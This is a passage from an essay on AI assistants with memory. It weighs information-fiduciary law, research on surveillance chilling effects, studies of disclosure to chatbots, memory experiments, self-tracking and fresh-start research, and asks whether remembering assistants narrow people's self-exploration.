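In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin argues that online companies that collect personal data and invite trust should have duties to their users similar to those of doctors and lawyers, but narrower. Doctors and lawyers learn intimate facts about clients who can't easily check their work, so the law treats them as fiduciaries, who owe their clients care, confidentiality and loyalty. Under his proposal, companies could still make money from the data, but not by using it against the people who provided it. The comparison suits a personal agent that reads someone's email and makes purchases for them better than it suits a social network.

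Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors already owe loyalty to their company and its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users' interests when the business depends on data and attention. They also feared that a vague duty would make dominant companies look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from limiting their size or changing their business models. Balkin answered in 2020 that a law could put the duty to users first, as other laws already restrict what managers may do for shareholders. This addresses the conflict between legal duties, but a company funded by advertising would still have a reason to do as little for its users as the law allows. A company funded by subscriptions would have less reason to do so, although it would also want to keep people from leaving.

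A duty of loyalty might have changed the Character.AI sale. Balkin thinks such duties should follow the data to whoever receives it. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, lawyers who sell a practice must notify their clients, who can take their files elsewhere. Character.AI's users had no comparable right under the $10 million agreement.

People already have some legal control over these records. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) explains that stored memories usually sit in searchable databases, so ordinary duties to let people see, correct and delete their data can apply. California's privacy law expressly covers inferences that a company uses to profile someone. A teacher in California could therefore challenge the line about his faith as well as the chats behind it, provided he knew the line was there.

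Portability, the right to take one's data to a competitor, addresses dependence on a single company. Dorri and Zwick expect it to weaken the hold of leading companies if services adopt compatible formats. But after a user moves, the old company still has a copy of the data unless it deletes it.

A store that only the user can open would protect people without relying on a company's loyalty. The company couldn't read the record, so it couldn't sell it or hand it over in readable form. This would not have helped Heppner, because the court addressed its order to him. It could also have kept the Tumbler Ridge conversations from the victims' families, which is a serious drawback. And it wouldn't protect anyone from a husband who knows the passcode. User control can also leave other people without control over records about them. For example, if Meta locked Muse's pages about a user's contacts,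 only the user would have power over those pages.

### A perfectly controlled record

If the teacher's assistant had all these protections, its owner would have to be loyal to him, nobody else could open his files, and he could move or delete them whenever he liked. Most of the power that Dorri and Zwick describe would be gone. But in March he could still open his profile and read that he is losing his faith. Pressly objects that control comes into play only once there is something to control, and on that view the harm would already have happened.

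A defender of control could propose letting the teacher forbid such conclusions in advance. But to forbid them selectively, the teacher would need to know in January that his faith would become the sensitive subject. He could instead turn off inference altogether and keep only his own words, which would leave him with something close to a searchable diary. But the woman who wants to know why she returns to the ministry every spring needs software that draws conclusions. Control lets each of them choose, but neither can get the software's insight into a question without letting it analyse that question.

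Loyalty is also harder to define for someone who is still deciding what to want. A lawyer can usually ask a client what outcome they want and work towards it. In January the teacher might tell his assistant to help him stay in the church, and in February he might ask for the best case against it. The assistant could stay loyal to the first request and treat the second as a lapse, or follow the second and drop an aim he may return to in April. Removing the company's conflicts of interest wouldn't settle which request the assistant should follow.

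## Does being recorded by a machine narrow what people try?

Over six months, the Sunday school teacher told his assistant about doubts he had told nobody at home, and the assistant kept a record of all of them. If people need unobserved space, a lasting record should make them ask less, or ask more carefully. Defenders of a full record can answer that he asked because he was talking to a machine, and might never have asked without one. Choosing between these views requires deciding whether software that reads and stores what people type is an observer, and then finding out how people behave when they know it is reading and storing their words.

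### Is a machine an observer?

In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was monitoring some Americans' international communications without warrants. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, defended the programme in the *Washington Post*. He wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not a sentient being. He also argued that having computers sift the messages first keeps intelligence officers from reading most of them.

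Others have relied on the same distinction. *Computer Processing and the Law* (2009) quotes an American appeals court that saw no invasion of privacy in a computer scanning millions of emails for viruses or pornography. Open Rights Group's *Automate and chill* reports that David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that computers don't get curious and can't be bribed or blackmailed. According to Schneier's *Surveillance by Algorithm* (2014), the NSA does not count an email as "collected" until someone reads it, however long it has been in a database.

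Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, gives this view a philosophical basis. In his example, someone leaves a diary in a café and returns to find that a stranger has held on to it without opening it. The owner lost control of the diary for a while but lost no privacy, because nobody gained access to what it said. By the same reasoning, an agency that stores millions of unread emails has invaded far less privacy than its critics suppose. Macnish still thinks storage can be harmful, because the stranger could have read the diary, and taking control of someone's information can be worse than violating their privacy.

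If privacy is control, as Westin and Roessler hold, the teacher loses some privacy as soon as a company can decide who reads his chats. Some defenders of this view have since refined their definition so that a threatened loss that never happens does not diminish privacy, which brings them closer to Macnish on the diary. Others think exposure alone diminishes it. They can point to the panopticon, a prison Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century, where inmates can't tell whether a guard in the central tower is looking. The inmates therefore have to behave as if a guard were always watching, even when the tower is empty.

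The most practical reply to Posner concerns what happens to the information a computer takes in. An essay published by The World (2015) contrasts a computer with a dog that sees its owner at home. The dog can't tell anyone, but a computer acts on what it processes, its operator may later change the privacy policy, and a criminal may break in. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, goes further and argues that people have always feared the consequences of scrutiny, not scrutiny by a mind as such. They talk freely in front of a refrigerator, but also in front of people who don't speak their language or have no power over them.

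Posner's argument applies less well to an assistant than to an email filter. A filter checks a message for a virus and moves on to the next, whereas the assistant may write a sentence about the teacher's faith and use it to answer him in September. Macnish could say that the teacher has lost no privacy until an employee opens the file, and still object to what the software does with the file before then.

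The teacher may also feel observed whatever philosophers decide. In *People Can Be So Fake* (2010), the legal scholar Ryan Calo draws on research showing that people react to machines that imitate humans as though someone were present. He warns that such interfaces "can exert a subtle chill on curiosity", so he thinks their design matters as well as the data they collect. On Calo's view, a friendly assistant could inhibit people even with its memory switched off, whereas on the ACLU's view people will hold back only as far as they expect something bad to follow. Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims about behaviour.

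### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, disclosed that the agency was collecting internet data on a vast scale. Millions of people learned at about the same time that a government might have a record of what they read, so researchers could compare their behaviour before and after.

Jonathon Penney (*Chilling Effects*, 2016) counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the subjects from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Views fell by about a fifth after the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. The comparison articles did not show the same break.

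Reading an encyclopedia is lawful and private, and it resembles what the teacher did when he asked for the best case for atheism. But public interest in terrorism probably rose after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 and then subsided for reasons unrelated to Snowden. Page counts also can't show whether the missing readers gave up on the subject or read about it elsewhere.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017). They had people rate 282 search terms on how likely each was to get them into trouble with the US government and how much it would embarrass them in front of a friend. After June 2013, searches for the terms rated most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly two points on Google's 100-point index. In the United States the drop was mainly in those terms, while elsewhere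 searches for personally sensitive terms fell too. The American results support the ACLU's position, since people seem to have avoided subjects on which a government might act against them and kept searching for those that would only embarrass them. The results elsewhere fit that position less well, because the NSA had little reason to care about searches that were merely embarrassing.

In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff tested for the effect in an experiment. She showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American air strikes against the Islamic State and asked whether they would comment on it, share it or otherwise give their views. Some had first read a reminder that the government monitors online activity. The reminder made people less willing to express opinions they thought were unpopular, mainly if they considered the surveillance justified. Stoycheff assigned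 the reminder at random, which Penney could not do, but she measured what people said they would do, in a single sitting. Friends can also see what someone says on Facebook, whereas a private chat has no such audience.

In *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance* (2022), Moritz Büchi, Noemi Festic and Michael Latzer think that research on sudden shocks may miss the more important case, which is the continuous, automated collection of people's digital traces by companies as well as states. People may respond to it with small adjustments that become habits, such as leaving a search unfinished or a comment unposted. These changes would be hard to detect because almost everyone lives under such collection, which leaves researchers few unaffected people for comparison. The paper mainly offers a model and a research agenda, but the difficulty it identifies also applies to assistants, because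 nobody can observe the questions users decide not to type.

### Behind a curtain in a phone factory

The best evidence that observation limits experimentation comes from a mobile phone factory in southern China. For *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein placed Chinese-born students on the assembly lines as ordinary workers. Their new colleagues taught them faster ways of doing the job, and to switch back to the official method when a manager came near. The workers hid these techniques because they expected that explaining an unapproved one would take more time than it was worth.

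Bernstein then hung curtains around four of the 32 production lines, which hid the workers from managers but not from others on the same line. Over the next five months, output on the curtained lines was 10 to 15% higher than on the others. Workers behind the curtain could swap tasks, try out an improvement and perfect it before showing it to anyone else. This is very close to Westin's claim that people need to test ideas before making them public.

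The result weakens the objection to recording itself, because the factory went on counting how many phones each line made. The curtain kept out managers who might stop the line and ask questions, but everyone on the line could still see a failed attempt. The workers needed protection from observers who might intervene, and they could experiment in front of colleagues who shared their interest in going home on time. They had also experimented before the curtain went up, but they had to hide it.

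Most workplace monitoring now involves software that logs keystrokes, calls or locations. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers. Monitoring had almost no relationship with performance (a correlation of −0.01) and a small one with stress (0.11). These are averages, and workers' attitudes were better where employers monitored less invasively and explained what they were doing. The studies don't test the teacher's situation, because someone can meet every target at work without trying anything new. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that any machine record makes people behave very differently.

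### Teenagers under monitoring

Teenagers experiment with beliefs and roles more than most adults do, and other people can monitor them more closely. Many American schools use software that scans pupils' searches, documents and messages and alerts staff to signs of trouble. In a survey the Center for Democracy and Technology published in 2021, 58% of high school students agreed that they didn't share their true thoughts or ideas because they knew about online monitoring. Eight in ten said they were more careful about what they searched for.

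The students were describing their own behaviour, and being "more careful" could mean avoiding pornography on a school laptop. But the survey is closer to the teacher's case than the Snowden research is, because software does the first reading and the worry is about ordinary life. It also fits the ACLU's argument. School software matters to a sixteen-year-old because a flagged message can reach a counsellor, a parent or the police.

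Research on families suggests that teenagers respond to monitoring by hiding more. In *Parental Monitoring* (2000), Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr studied 703 Swedish fourteen-year-olds and their parents. Parents who knew a lot about their children's lives had learned it mostly because the children told them, and much less by asking questions or setting rules. Skyler Hawk and colleagues later followed nearly 500 Dutch adolescents. When the adolescents felt that their parents invaded their privacy, they tended to become more secretive, and their parents ended up knowing less. Neither study randomly assigned how much parents monitored their children, and a child's secrecy may also lead parents to snoop.

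A teenager who becomes secretive may still be experimenting where adults can't see her, as the factory workers did, and an assistant could now be one of the places she goes. The parental controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025 let parents switch off memory for a teenager's account but did not let them read the chats. Keeping the chats private protects her from the people with most power over her at sixteen, though she might not think about the company's record of them until she is older.

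### Telling things to a machine

*It's only a computer* (Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues, 2014) provides opposing evidence. Participants answered health-screening questions from a human-looking character on a screen. The researchers told some of them that software controlled the character and told others that a person in another room did, regardless of which was true. Those who believed they were talking to software reported less fear of disclosing things and made less effort to create a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to open up.

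Those observers worked from recordings. The researchers recorded both groups, so the difference came from believing that a person was listening at that moment. This is the experiment's most relevant detail for machine memory because it suggests that a live human judge inhibits people more than a record that humans may see later, at least when the record belongs to a research team that participants trust.

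Later interviews contain similar accounts. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), people trying out a digital health diary told it about matters they would not normally have been comfortable discussing with other people, such as a relative's death. One said they "wouldn't want to bother" friends with some of it. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), five of 15 people interviewed by an AI felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be observing or evaluating them. But some gave shallower answers because they felt no obligation to engage a listener.

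People may also confide in machines because they trust them with data. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) summarises research by S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues in which people confided more readily in a chatbot than in a person because they assumed their information would be safer with a machine. That assumption could turn out to be false. A data breach would undermine the teacher's reason for confiding in the assistant if he does so because he thinks his words are safe, but not if he does so because it can't look shocked.

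Not all of the newest experiments have found this openness. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question of whether they ever saw or heard things that others didn't. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 among those who imagined a doctor in the room, 4.23 among those who imagined a doctor messaging online, and 3.85 among those who imagined a chatbot. People did not feel significantly less constrained with the chatbot either.

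The chatbot differed significantly only from the in-person doctor, and the comparison with the online doctor is hard to interpret because many people in that group also thought they were dealing with a machine. Participants also only imagined the consultation, which is a weak substitute for having one. But the consequences they imagined may explain the result, since admitting to hallucinations can lead to a diagnosis and patients may want someone accountable to hear it. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* reviews similarly mixed results for social robots. In one experiment, people disclosed more and more to a robot over ten conversations, but in another they shared more with a human.

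The benefits people expect also matter. In *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) presented scenarios to a representative sample of 1,388 Dutch adults. People who saw more benefits in a health chatbot were more willing to share personal information with it, and people who saw more risks were less willing. They were also less inclined to use a chatbot at all for sensitive conditions. Studies of existing users miss people who avoid chatbots for that reason.

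People who do use chatbots often worry about privacy but confide in them anyway. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive, more so than their emails. Yet the people with mental health disorders interviewed for *A Conditional Companion* (2026) hardly discussed privacy, although they told chatbots about their struggles in detail. The 21 people in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), who also used chatbots for mental health support, could name ways a leak might hurt their careers or relationships, but tended to think the benefits were greater. Someone who can't afford a therapist also loses possible support by holding back.

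None of this research shows that people experiment more with machines, because telling a secret is different from trying out an idea. The teacher could disclose a great deal about his childhood in the church without questioning any of it. He could also ask for the best case for atheism, as if for a lesson plan, without disclosing anything. A chilling effect on self-formation would appear mainly as fewer requests like that one, which studies that count personal facts would not detect.

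### Switching memory on and off

Most of these studies compare a machine with a person. The narrower question for an assistant with memory is whether people behave differently with a machine that remembers than with one that forgets. Two experiments come close to testing this directly, and each tested a part that the other left out.

In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) varied whether a chatbot told people it would remember them. They had 127 Americans chat with the bot twice, about a day apart. For half of them, the bot introduced itself as a friendly stranger that would not remember the conversation. For the rest, it introduced itself as a friendly companion that would remember and get to know them, and it showed them their first conversation at the second session. One session dealt with loneliness and lost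 relationships and the other with hobbies, in random order.

When the bot asked about loneliness first, people were more comfortable with the stranger than with the companion, averaging about 5.9 compared with 5.2 on a seven-point scale. One participant wrote of the stranger, "It wouldn't remember anything so I YOLO'd and shared personal info". Another kept some answers about relationships vague when talking to the companion. But when the bot asked about hobbies first, the gap in comfort disappeared, and people enjoyed the later conversation about loneliness more with the companion. In both orders, there was no significant difference between the stranger and the companion in how honest people said they had been or how much they wrote, although answers to the stranger were somewhat longer on average.

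This is the clearest sign so far that a promise to remember can make people uneasy, and that the unease may wear off within a day. But the study is a limited test of memory, because the stranger and the companion also promised different relationships. Some people may have disliked the companion's offer of closeness rather than its promise to remember. The chats lasted only three or four minutes, and the bot chose every subject. The promise to forget was also untrue, because the researchers logged what everyone typed, though they did not read it.

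In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) did the reverse by changing what the assistant remembered without telling people. They had 992 people talk to an AI model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model received a growing summary of their earlier conversations, a second group's received a profile based on a questionnaire, and the control group's started afresh each day.

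People whose model remembered did not describe their conversations as deeper or more intimate than the control group did. They also didn't report more regret about what they had shared or find the model creepier. The researchers used another model to count the feelings, opinions, experiences and facts in what participants had typed. The group with memory averaged 3.34, compared with 3.04 in the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The counts rose over the week in every group. They rose slightly faster in the group with memory, and this difference was statistically significant, but the researchers had not registered the analysis in advance or corrected it for multiple comparisons.

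So five days with a model that remembered them did not make people disclose less, and may have led them to disclose a little more. They seem to have noticed something, since they felt considerably better known by the model than the control group did. But they learned which group they had been in only after the study, and the researchers had told the model not to mention its summary or speculate about people beyond what they had said. The experiment therefore left out a clear statement that the assistant was keeping a record and any claims about users that they had not made themselves, both of which might have worried the Sunday school teacher.

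A smaller study, *MEM-STRESS* (2026), compared two versions of a stress-management chatbot, one of which remembered measurements from a ring the user wore. Users of that version wrote more about their bodies (a difference of 0.56 standard deviations), but not significantly more about distress or emotions. The stored data seems to have affected what people talked about without making them more or less open. This is more relevant to Cohen's concern about software that keeps adjusting a person's surroundings than to concerns about fear of being recorded. Users of the version without memory did not seem relieved, and one wished the chatbot could look through past conversations for patterns of stress.

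Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues, in *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management*, analysed 4,415 phone calls between an AI and patients, who were 72 years old on average. Calls lasted about two and a half minutes longer for each stored memory that the AI used. Among calls that patients completed, the difference shrank to about half a minute per memory. Longer calls may also have given the AI more chances to bring up memories, rather than memories making the calls longer. Most of the researchers worked for the company that makes the system.

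They also cite earlier studies in which people disclosed more to systems with memory. One compared two groups of isolated people in South Korea who received weekly check-up calls from a chatbot, which had memory for only one group. Officials monitored the recordings and got in touch if someone was skipping meals or unwell. People's openness under official monitoring is easier to explain if they fear the consequences of being observed rather than observation itself, because the likely consequence here was help. However, the two groups lived in different districts, and the researchers excluded people whose chatbot had never brought up a memory, so the comparison was far from random.

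Some people limit what chatbots remember about them. People interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) let chatbots remember practical details but kept sensitive matters private. Three students in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) already used temporary chats, which ChatGPT leaves out of its memory. Others prefer to leave memory on. One participant in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) expected the chatbot to work much worse without it, and some participants were unsure what switching it off would do.

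If a user drops a subject to keep it from the assistant, that is a small chilling effect. If she takes it to a temporary chat or a friend instead, she is managing her boundaries much as Cohen says people always have. But she can do this only if she knows about the record. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that more than 95% of some 7,000 updates to ChatGPT's memory happened without a request from the user, which closely matches Dash and colleagues' finding. People who don't realise that a question about divinity schools will enter a profile won't hold it back, and may be dismayed to find it there later.

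### From the NSA to a helpful assistant

The surveillance findings probably overstate how much a remembering assistant inhibits its users. The people who avoided Wikipedia's article on car bombs gave up very little, and they feared a government that could put them on a list. The teacher benefits from asking honest questions, because vague ones get him worse answers. He also chose to use the assistant, whereas the Wikipedia readers did not choose NSA surveillance. Beets and colleagues' finding about perceived benefits suggests that these differences matter.

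The assistant's recording goes further in other respects. It keeps whole paragraphs of the teacher's arguments with himself, while Penney's readers left a trace only of which page they opened. The 2013 disclosures made people think about surveillance, but a lasting profile rewritten in the background gives them little reason to. The factory workers could change what they were doing when they saw a manager coming, but the teacher can't adjust to a reader who may turn up in five years.

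If people respond to consequences, their behaviour could also change quickly when the consequences do. Court orders for chat logs and the sale of Character.AI's conversations have already shown users that other people may obtain what they type. Researchers could apply Penney's method to these events by comparing how often people asked assistants about sensitive and ordinary subjects before and after each one became news. A company could do this using only totals, without anyone reading a chat. A sharp drop in questions about illness, sexuality or faith would show that users are open now because they don't think about who might read the record.

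### An experiment that would settle it

A better test would combine what Cox and Akbulut did separately. Researchers would recruit people who already use an assistant and randomly assign them to four groups, two using an assistant with memory and two using one without. In each pair, one group would get a plain explanation of what the assistant keeps and a weekly reminder, while the other would see only the usual settings page. The researchers would have to honor any promise that nothing would be kept. People would use the assistant as they liked for at least six months, because Cox and colleagues saw unease fade overnight and a change of faith can take half a year.

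The main outcome would be the range of what people ask, especially whether they explore views and ways of life other than their own. Researchers who read the chats would become observers themselves, so software on each person's device could sort the questions by subject and send back only weekly totals. Participants would also report, in a form that protected each person's privacy, which subjects they had avoided and whether they had taken them to a search engine, a friend or nobody. The career trial that Nepal and colleagues analysed used scales for how far people explore and identify with their commitments, and the same scales could measure whether any narrowing affected self-formation.

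Such a trial would have to be large. Akbulut and colleagues calculated that they needed 380 people per group for a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting a difference of 0.1 would take nine times as many people, or about 3,400 per group and nearly 14,000 in all. An AI company could easily recruit that many, but participants might then doubt its promise to forget.

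If people who knew about the memory explored less than people who knew there was none, and did not make up for it elsewhere, that would support the objection to capture, and the size of the gap would show how much self-formation is at stake. If the range narrowed just as much among people who had never thought about the memory, fear could not be the reason, and the assistant's tailored answers would be the likelier cause. If all four groups explored equally widely, Benn could still say that the company had no right to draw conclusions about the teacher's faith, but it would be hard to argue that the record had kept people like the teacher from asking.

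## Do records of the self hold people to their past?

Even people who ask an assistant whatever they like may find it harder to change if everything they asked stays on file. Burkell expects this because she thinks people need the unimportant parts of their past to fade. Defenders of a full record expect it to make change easier, since someone who can see the past clearly can choose to depart from it. Hardly anyone has tested these predictions on users of AI assistants, but psychologists have studied what happens when people count what they do, make a fresh start, can't forget, or talk to someone who has already formed an opinion of them.

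### Counting steps and pages

*Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes six experiments by Jordan Etkin, a marketing professor at Duke, on how measuring an activity affects the person doing it. In the first, 105 students coloured simple shapes for ten minutes. Those who got a running count of the shapes they had finished coloured more of them, but enjoyed it less and coloured less creatively. In the second, 95 students recorded their thoughts during a day of walking. Those who checked a pedometer walked further than those whose display Etkin had taped shut, but enjoyed walking less, even though they had chosen to wear the device. A variation with 100 people had the same result, and those who could see their steps also ended the day less happy and satisfied.

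The effect continued after the counting stopped. Etkin had 236 people read for eight minutes, then for two more without any measurement. Those who had seen a page count during the first eight minutes read less in the last two. In another experiment, with 310 readers, a page count made reading less enjoyable unless Etkin had described the reading beforehand as useful and educational. She concluded that counting draws attention to output and makes an enjoyable activity feel more like work.

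The Sunday school teacher's evening of arguing for atheism was a kind of play. If his assistant told him that this was his ninth conversation about leaving the church, he might start to treat his curiosity as a project he ought to finish. His situation is very different from colouring shapes, but the drop in creativity in that task at least suggests that people try fewer things when they are watching a total.

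The taped pedometers also counted steps, so the difference came from seeing the number. But the students wearing them thought they were testing the device's comfort, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a record they know about but never look at. Arigo and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in physical activity caused by measurement itself and found no pattern that met their criteria for significance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a record burdens people merely by existing, because few people would mind a record of their steps as much as one of their religious doubts.

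Flora and Brown (2021), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, object that Etkin paid people to do brief tasks they had little interest in. They surveyed 34 keen cyclists at a training camp in Mallorca and a triathlon club's awards dinner. The 32 who used a bike computer said on average that it made cycling more enjoyable, but the survey probably missed people who had given up the computer or the sport because the numbers spoiled their pleasure in cycling. *Living by the numbers* reports two online experiments with 331 people, in which self-quantification raised the motivation participants expected to have. Jain, Pradhan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-quantification and consumer well-being*, combined results from 88 studies and found a weak positive correlation between self-quantification and well-being (0.15), although tracking was also associated with worse body image and lower self-esteem. None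 of this work repeats Etkin's experiments, so her results remain plausible but still lack a good independent test.

### Staying on course

There is much more evidence that monitoring helps people reach goals. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016), which Schimpf and colleagues cite, analyzes 138 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned almost 20,000 people to monitor their progress or to a comparison group. The average benefit was 0.40 standard deviations. This estimate may be too high, because small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished. A statistical correction for this reduced it to 0.19, but Harkin and colleagues suspect that the correction went too far. The better-powered studies gave 0.33.

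Several of their comparisons bear on an assistant with memory. Writing progress down helped more than just noticing it (0.43 compared with 0.29), and monitoring had a larger effect in public (0.55) than in private (0.19). A private assistant might fall between the two, since Schimpf and colleagues found that people felt accountable even to software. Comparing themselves with their own past helped people as much as comparing themselves with a future target (0.43 and 0.41), so looking back did not keep them from improving. The father who used to lose his temper could reasonably find this encouraging.

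Monitoring can also backfire. In one study in the analysis, people who tracked their sun exposure with a meter spent more time in the sun and got more sunburn than people without one. Without prompting, people often avoid checking their progress, which Harkin and colleagues call the ostrich problem. The experiments worked partly because researchers got participants to check theirs.

But the goals in these studies were mostly lower blood pressure, weight loss and more exercise, and success meant reaching them. The analysis does not measure whether people came to want something else. Suppose the woman who keeps returning to the ministry has told her assistant that she wants to become a department head. Monitoring would probably help her get there, even if she would have been happier at divinity school. So these findings are strong evidence that monitoring helps people bring their behaviour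 into line with a goal they already have, but they provide almost no evidence on how it affects whether people give up a goal.

### Archives that nobody opens

Bell and Gemmell hoped that people who recorded everything would learn from it. Abigail Sellen and Steve Whittaker, who study how people use technology, replied in 2010 that hardly anyone used such archives. Few lifelogging systems were in widespread use even in the laboratories that built them. Images from a wearable camera helped people recall their days, but the benefit fell sharply within three months. When researchers asked people with large digital collections to choose the objects in their homes that held memories, less than 2% of their choices were digital. People with thousands of digital photos never opened most of them.

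Better search tools did not solve the problem because people seldom used them. Sellen and Whittaker advised designers to stop trying to capture everything and focus on what people have trouble remembering, such as things they intend to do. They also pointed out that a photo or log is a cue, not a memory. It may bring back an experience, or it may only lead someone to infer what must have happened. The teacher's old chats could mislead him about February by prompting such an inference.

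Research on committed self-trackers has similar findings. Epstein and colleagues (2015) found that people track themselves to change their behaviour, to document an activity or out of curiosity. Choe and colleagues (2014) analysed talks that members of the Quantified Self movement, who track many aspects of their lives, had given about their projects. Some had tracked so much that they tired of it, and others had not recorded the circumstances that would have explained their numbers. For *A Quantified Past* (2016), Chris Elsden and colleagues interviewed 15 long-term trackers about how they made sense of old data, and found that the trackers had to supply much of the meaning themselves. According to *AI-Mediated Self*, studies of fitness trackers, mood trackers and lifelogs have often found anxiety and self-criticism instead of the self-improvement that designers had promised.

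For *Beyond Abandonment to Next Steps* (2016), some of the same researchers surveyed 193 people and interviewed 12 about life after they stopped tracking. Some felt guilty about stopping, and others felt freer. These studies describe people's experiences but don't compare trackers with similar people who never tracked anything, so they can't show whether tracking made anyone more fixed or more changeable.

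If people rarely open their archives, the archives can't do much to hold them to their past or help them leave it. An assistant changes this because it searches for the user, and may do so without being asked. In one experiment Sellen and Whittaker describe, people chose a quick memory aid over a more accurate one that took longer to use. So someone who can get a summary of the past six years in ten seconds may rely on it even when looking through the chats would have shown it was wrong.

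### Mondays, birthdays and clean slates

People often try to change on a particular date. *The Fresh Start Effect* (Dai, Milkman and Riis, 2014) examined how often 11,912 students visited a university gym. The students were 33.4% more likely to go at the start of a week, 47.1% more likely at the start of a semester and 7.5% more likely after a birthday, unless it was their twenty-first. The rise at the start of a semester may partly reflect how busy students are by the end of it. American searches for "diet" also rose by 82.1% at the new year, but searches for "laundry" and "gardening" did not follow this pattern.

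Dai and colleagues suggest that these dates let people assign their failures to an earlier period, and so to a former self. They cite research in which people who had recovered from an addiction often described their earlier selves as someone else. The students still remembered skipping the gym the week before, but they had stopped treating it as a fact about who they were now, so the finding does not support forgetting. The gym also had a complete record of their lapses, because they swiped a card at the door. That record did not stop them from starting again, presumably because nobody brought it up.

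The gym study could not test this explanation directly. Dai, Milkman and Riis (2015) followed it with five experiments that varied how they described a date. In an online survey, calling 20 March the first day of spring rather than the third Thursday in March increased the share of people who chose to get a reminder about a goal that day by 354%, according to Behavioral Scientist's *New Year's Resolutions Failed?*. But choosing a reminder takes no effort, and large studies of actual behaviour have mixed results. Beshears, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Using fresh starts to nudge increased retirement savings*, wrote to 6,082 university employees and found that more of them agreed to save more from a future date when the letter presented that date as a new beginning. In a trial with more than 13,000 people, reminders to take medication worked no better when they arrived around a birthday or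 the new year. Dai and Milkman worked on both studies, so there is less independent evidence for the effect than the number of papers suggests.

Dai has also studied the effects of wiping the record. UCLA Anderson Review's *Not All Second Chances Are Good Ones* reports that a reset helped people who had recently struggled but made top performers less motivated and less successful. Part of her evidence comes from baseball players who changed teams mid-season. Players who moved to the other league started again with blank season statistics, while those who moved within their league kept their old ones. The reset helped weak hitters and hurt strong ones. If the same is true of assistants, deleting everything would suit the teacher in a bad year better than the father who can see that he has kept his temper for two years.

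Expecting a clean slate can also do harm. UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment by Minjung Koo, Dai and colleagues in which people encouraged to think of 1 February as a fresh start worked more slowly at an online task on 31 January and did not make up for it afterwards. Dai and Li (2018) also conclude in a review that fresh starts sometimes fail to motivate people or even discourage them. Someone who knew that an assistant would forget everything on the first of each month might put off a difficult change until then.

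None of these experiments included a companion with a long memory. Suppose the woman decides on New Year's Day to visit a divinity school, and her assistant replies that she made the same plan last January and dropped it within three weeks. If people get the energy to begin from seeing their past self as a former self, the reply might take that energy away just as she is starting. It might also help her plan for the third week. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving people who had just set a goal either a reminder of their last attempt or no reminder.

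### People who remember almost every day

A few people come close to total memory without any technology. In 2006 Elizabeth Parker, Larry Cahill and James McGaugh described a woman, later identified as Jill Price, who could say what she had done on almost any date since her teens. She had written to them, "Most have called it a gift but I call it a burden." Psychologists now call the condition highly superior autobiographical memory.

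Defenders of forgetting tend to cite Price's case, but others with the same ability like having it. The actress Marilu Henner, for example, has written a book advising readers to improve their memories of their own lives. People who suffer from an unusual memory also have more reason than others to contact a memory researcher, as Price did, so the first published case was likely to be an unhappy one.

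Later research confirmed that the ability exists but suggests it is not much like a recording. Aurora LePort and colleagues (2012) tested 11 people with it, who did about as well as others on most standard memory tests and reported more obsessive tendencies. Lawrence Patihis and colleagues (2013) compared 20 such people with 38 others and found them just as prone to false memories. The obsessive tendencies matter because people who keep going over their past will remember more of it. Thinking about her life all day may have made Price feel burdened, and it may also partly explain her memory.

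These studies measured how much people remembered, not whether they went on to change jobs, faiths or friends less often than other people, so they can't show that people need to forget in order to change. Price's account does convey how it feels to keep remembering the past without choosing to. An assistant's user could avoid much of that if the assistant didn't bring up old matters, even if it had stored every word.

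### Describing yourself to someone

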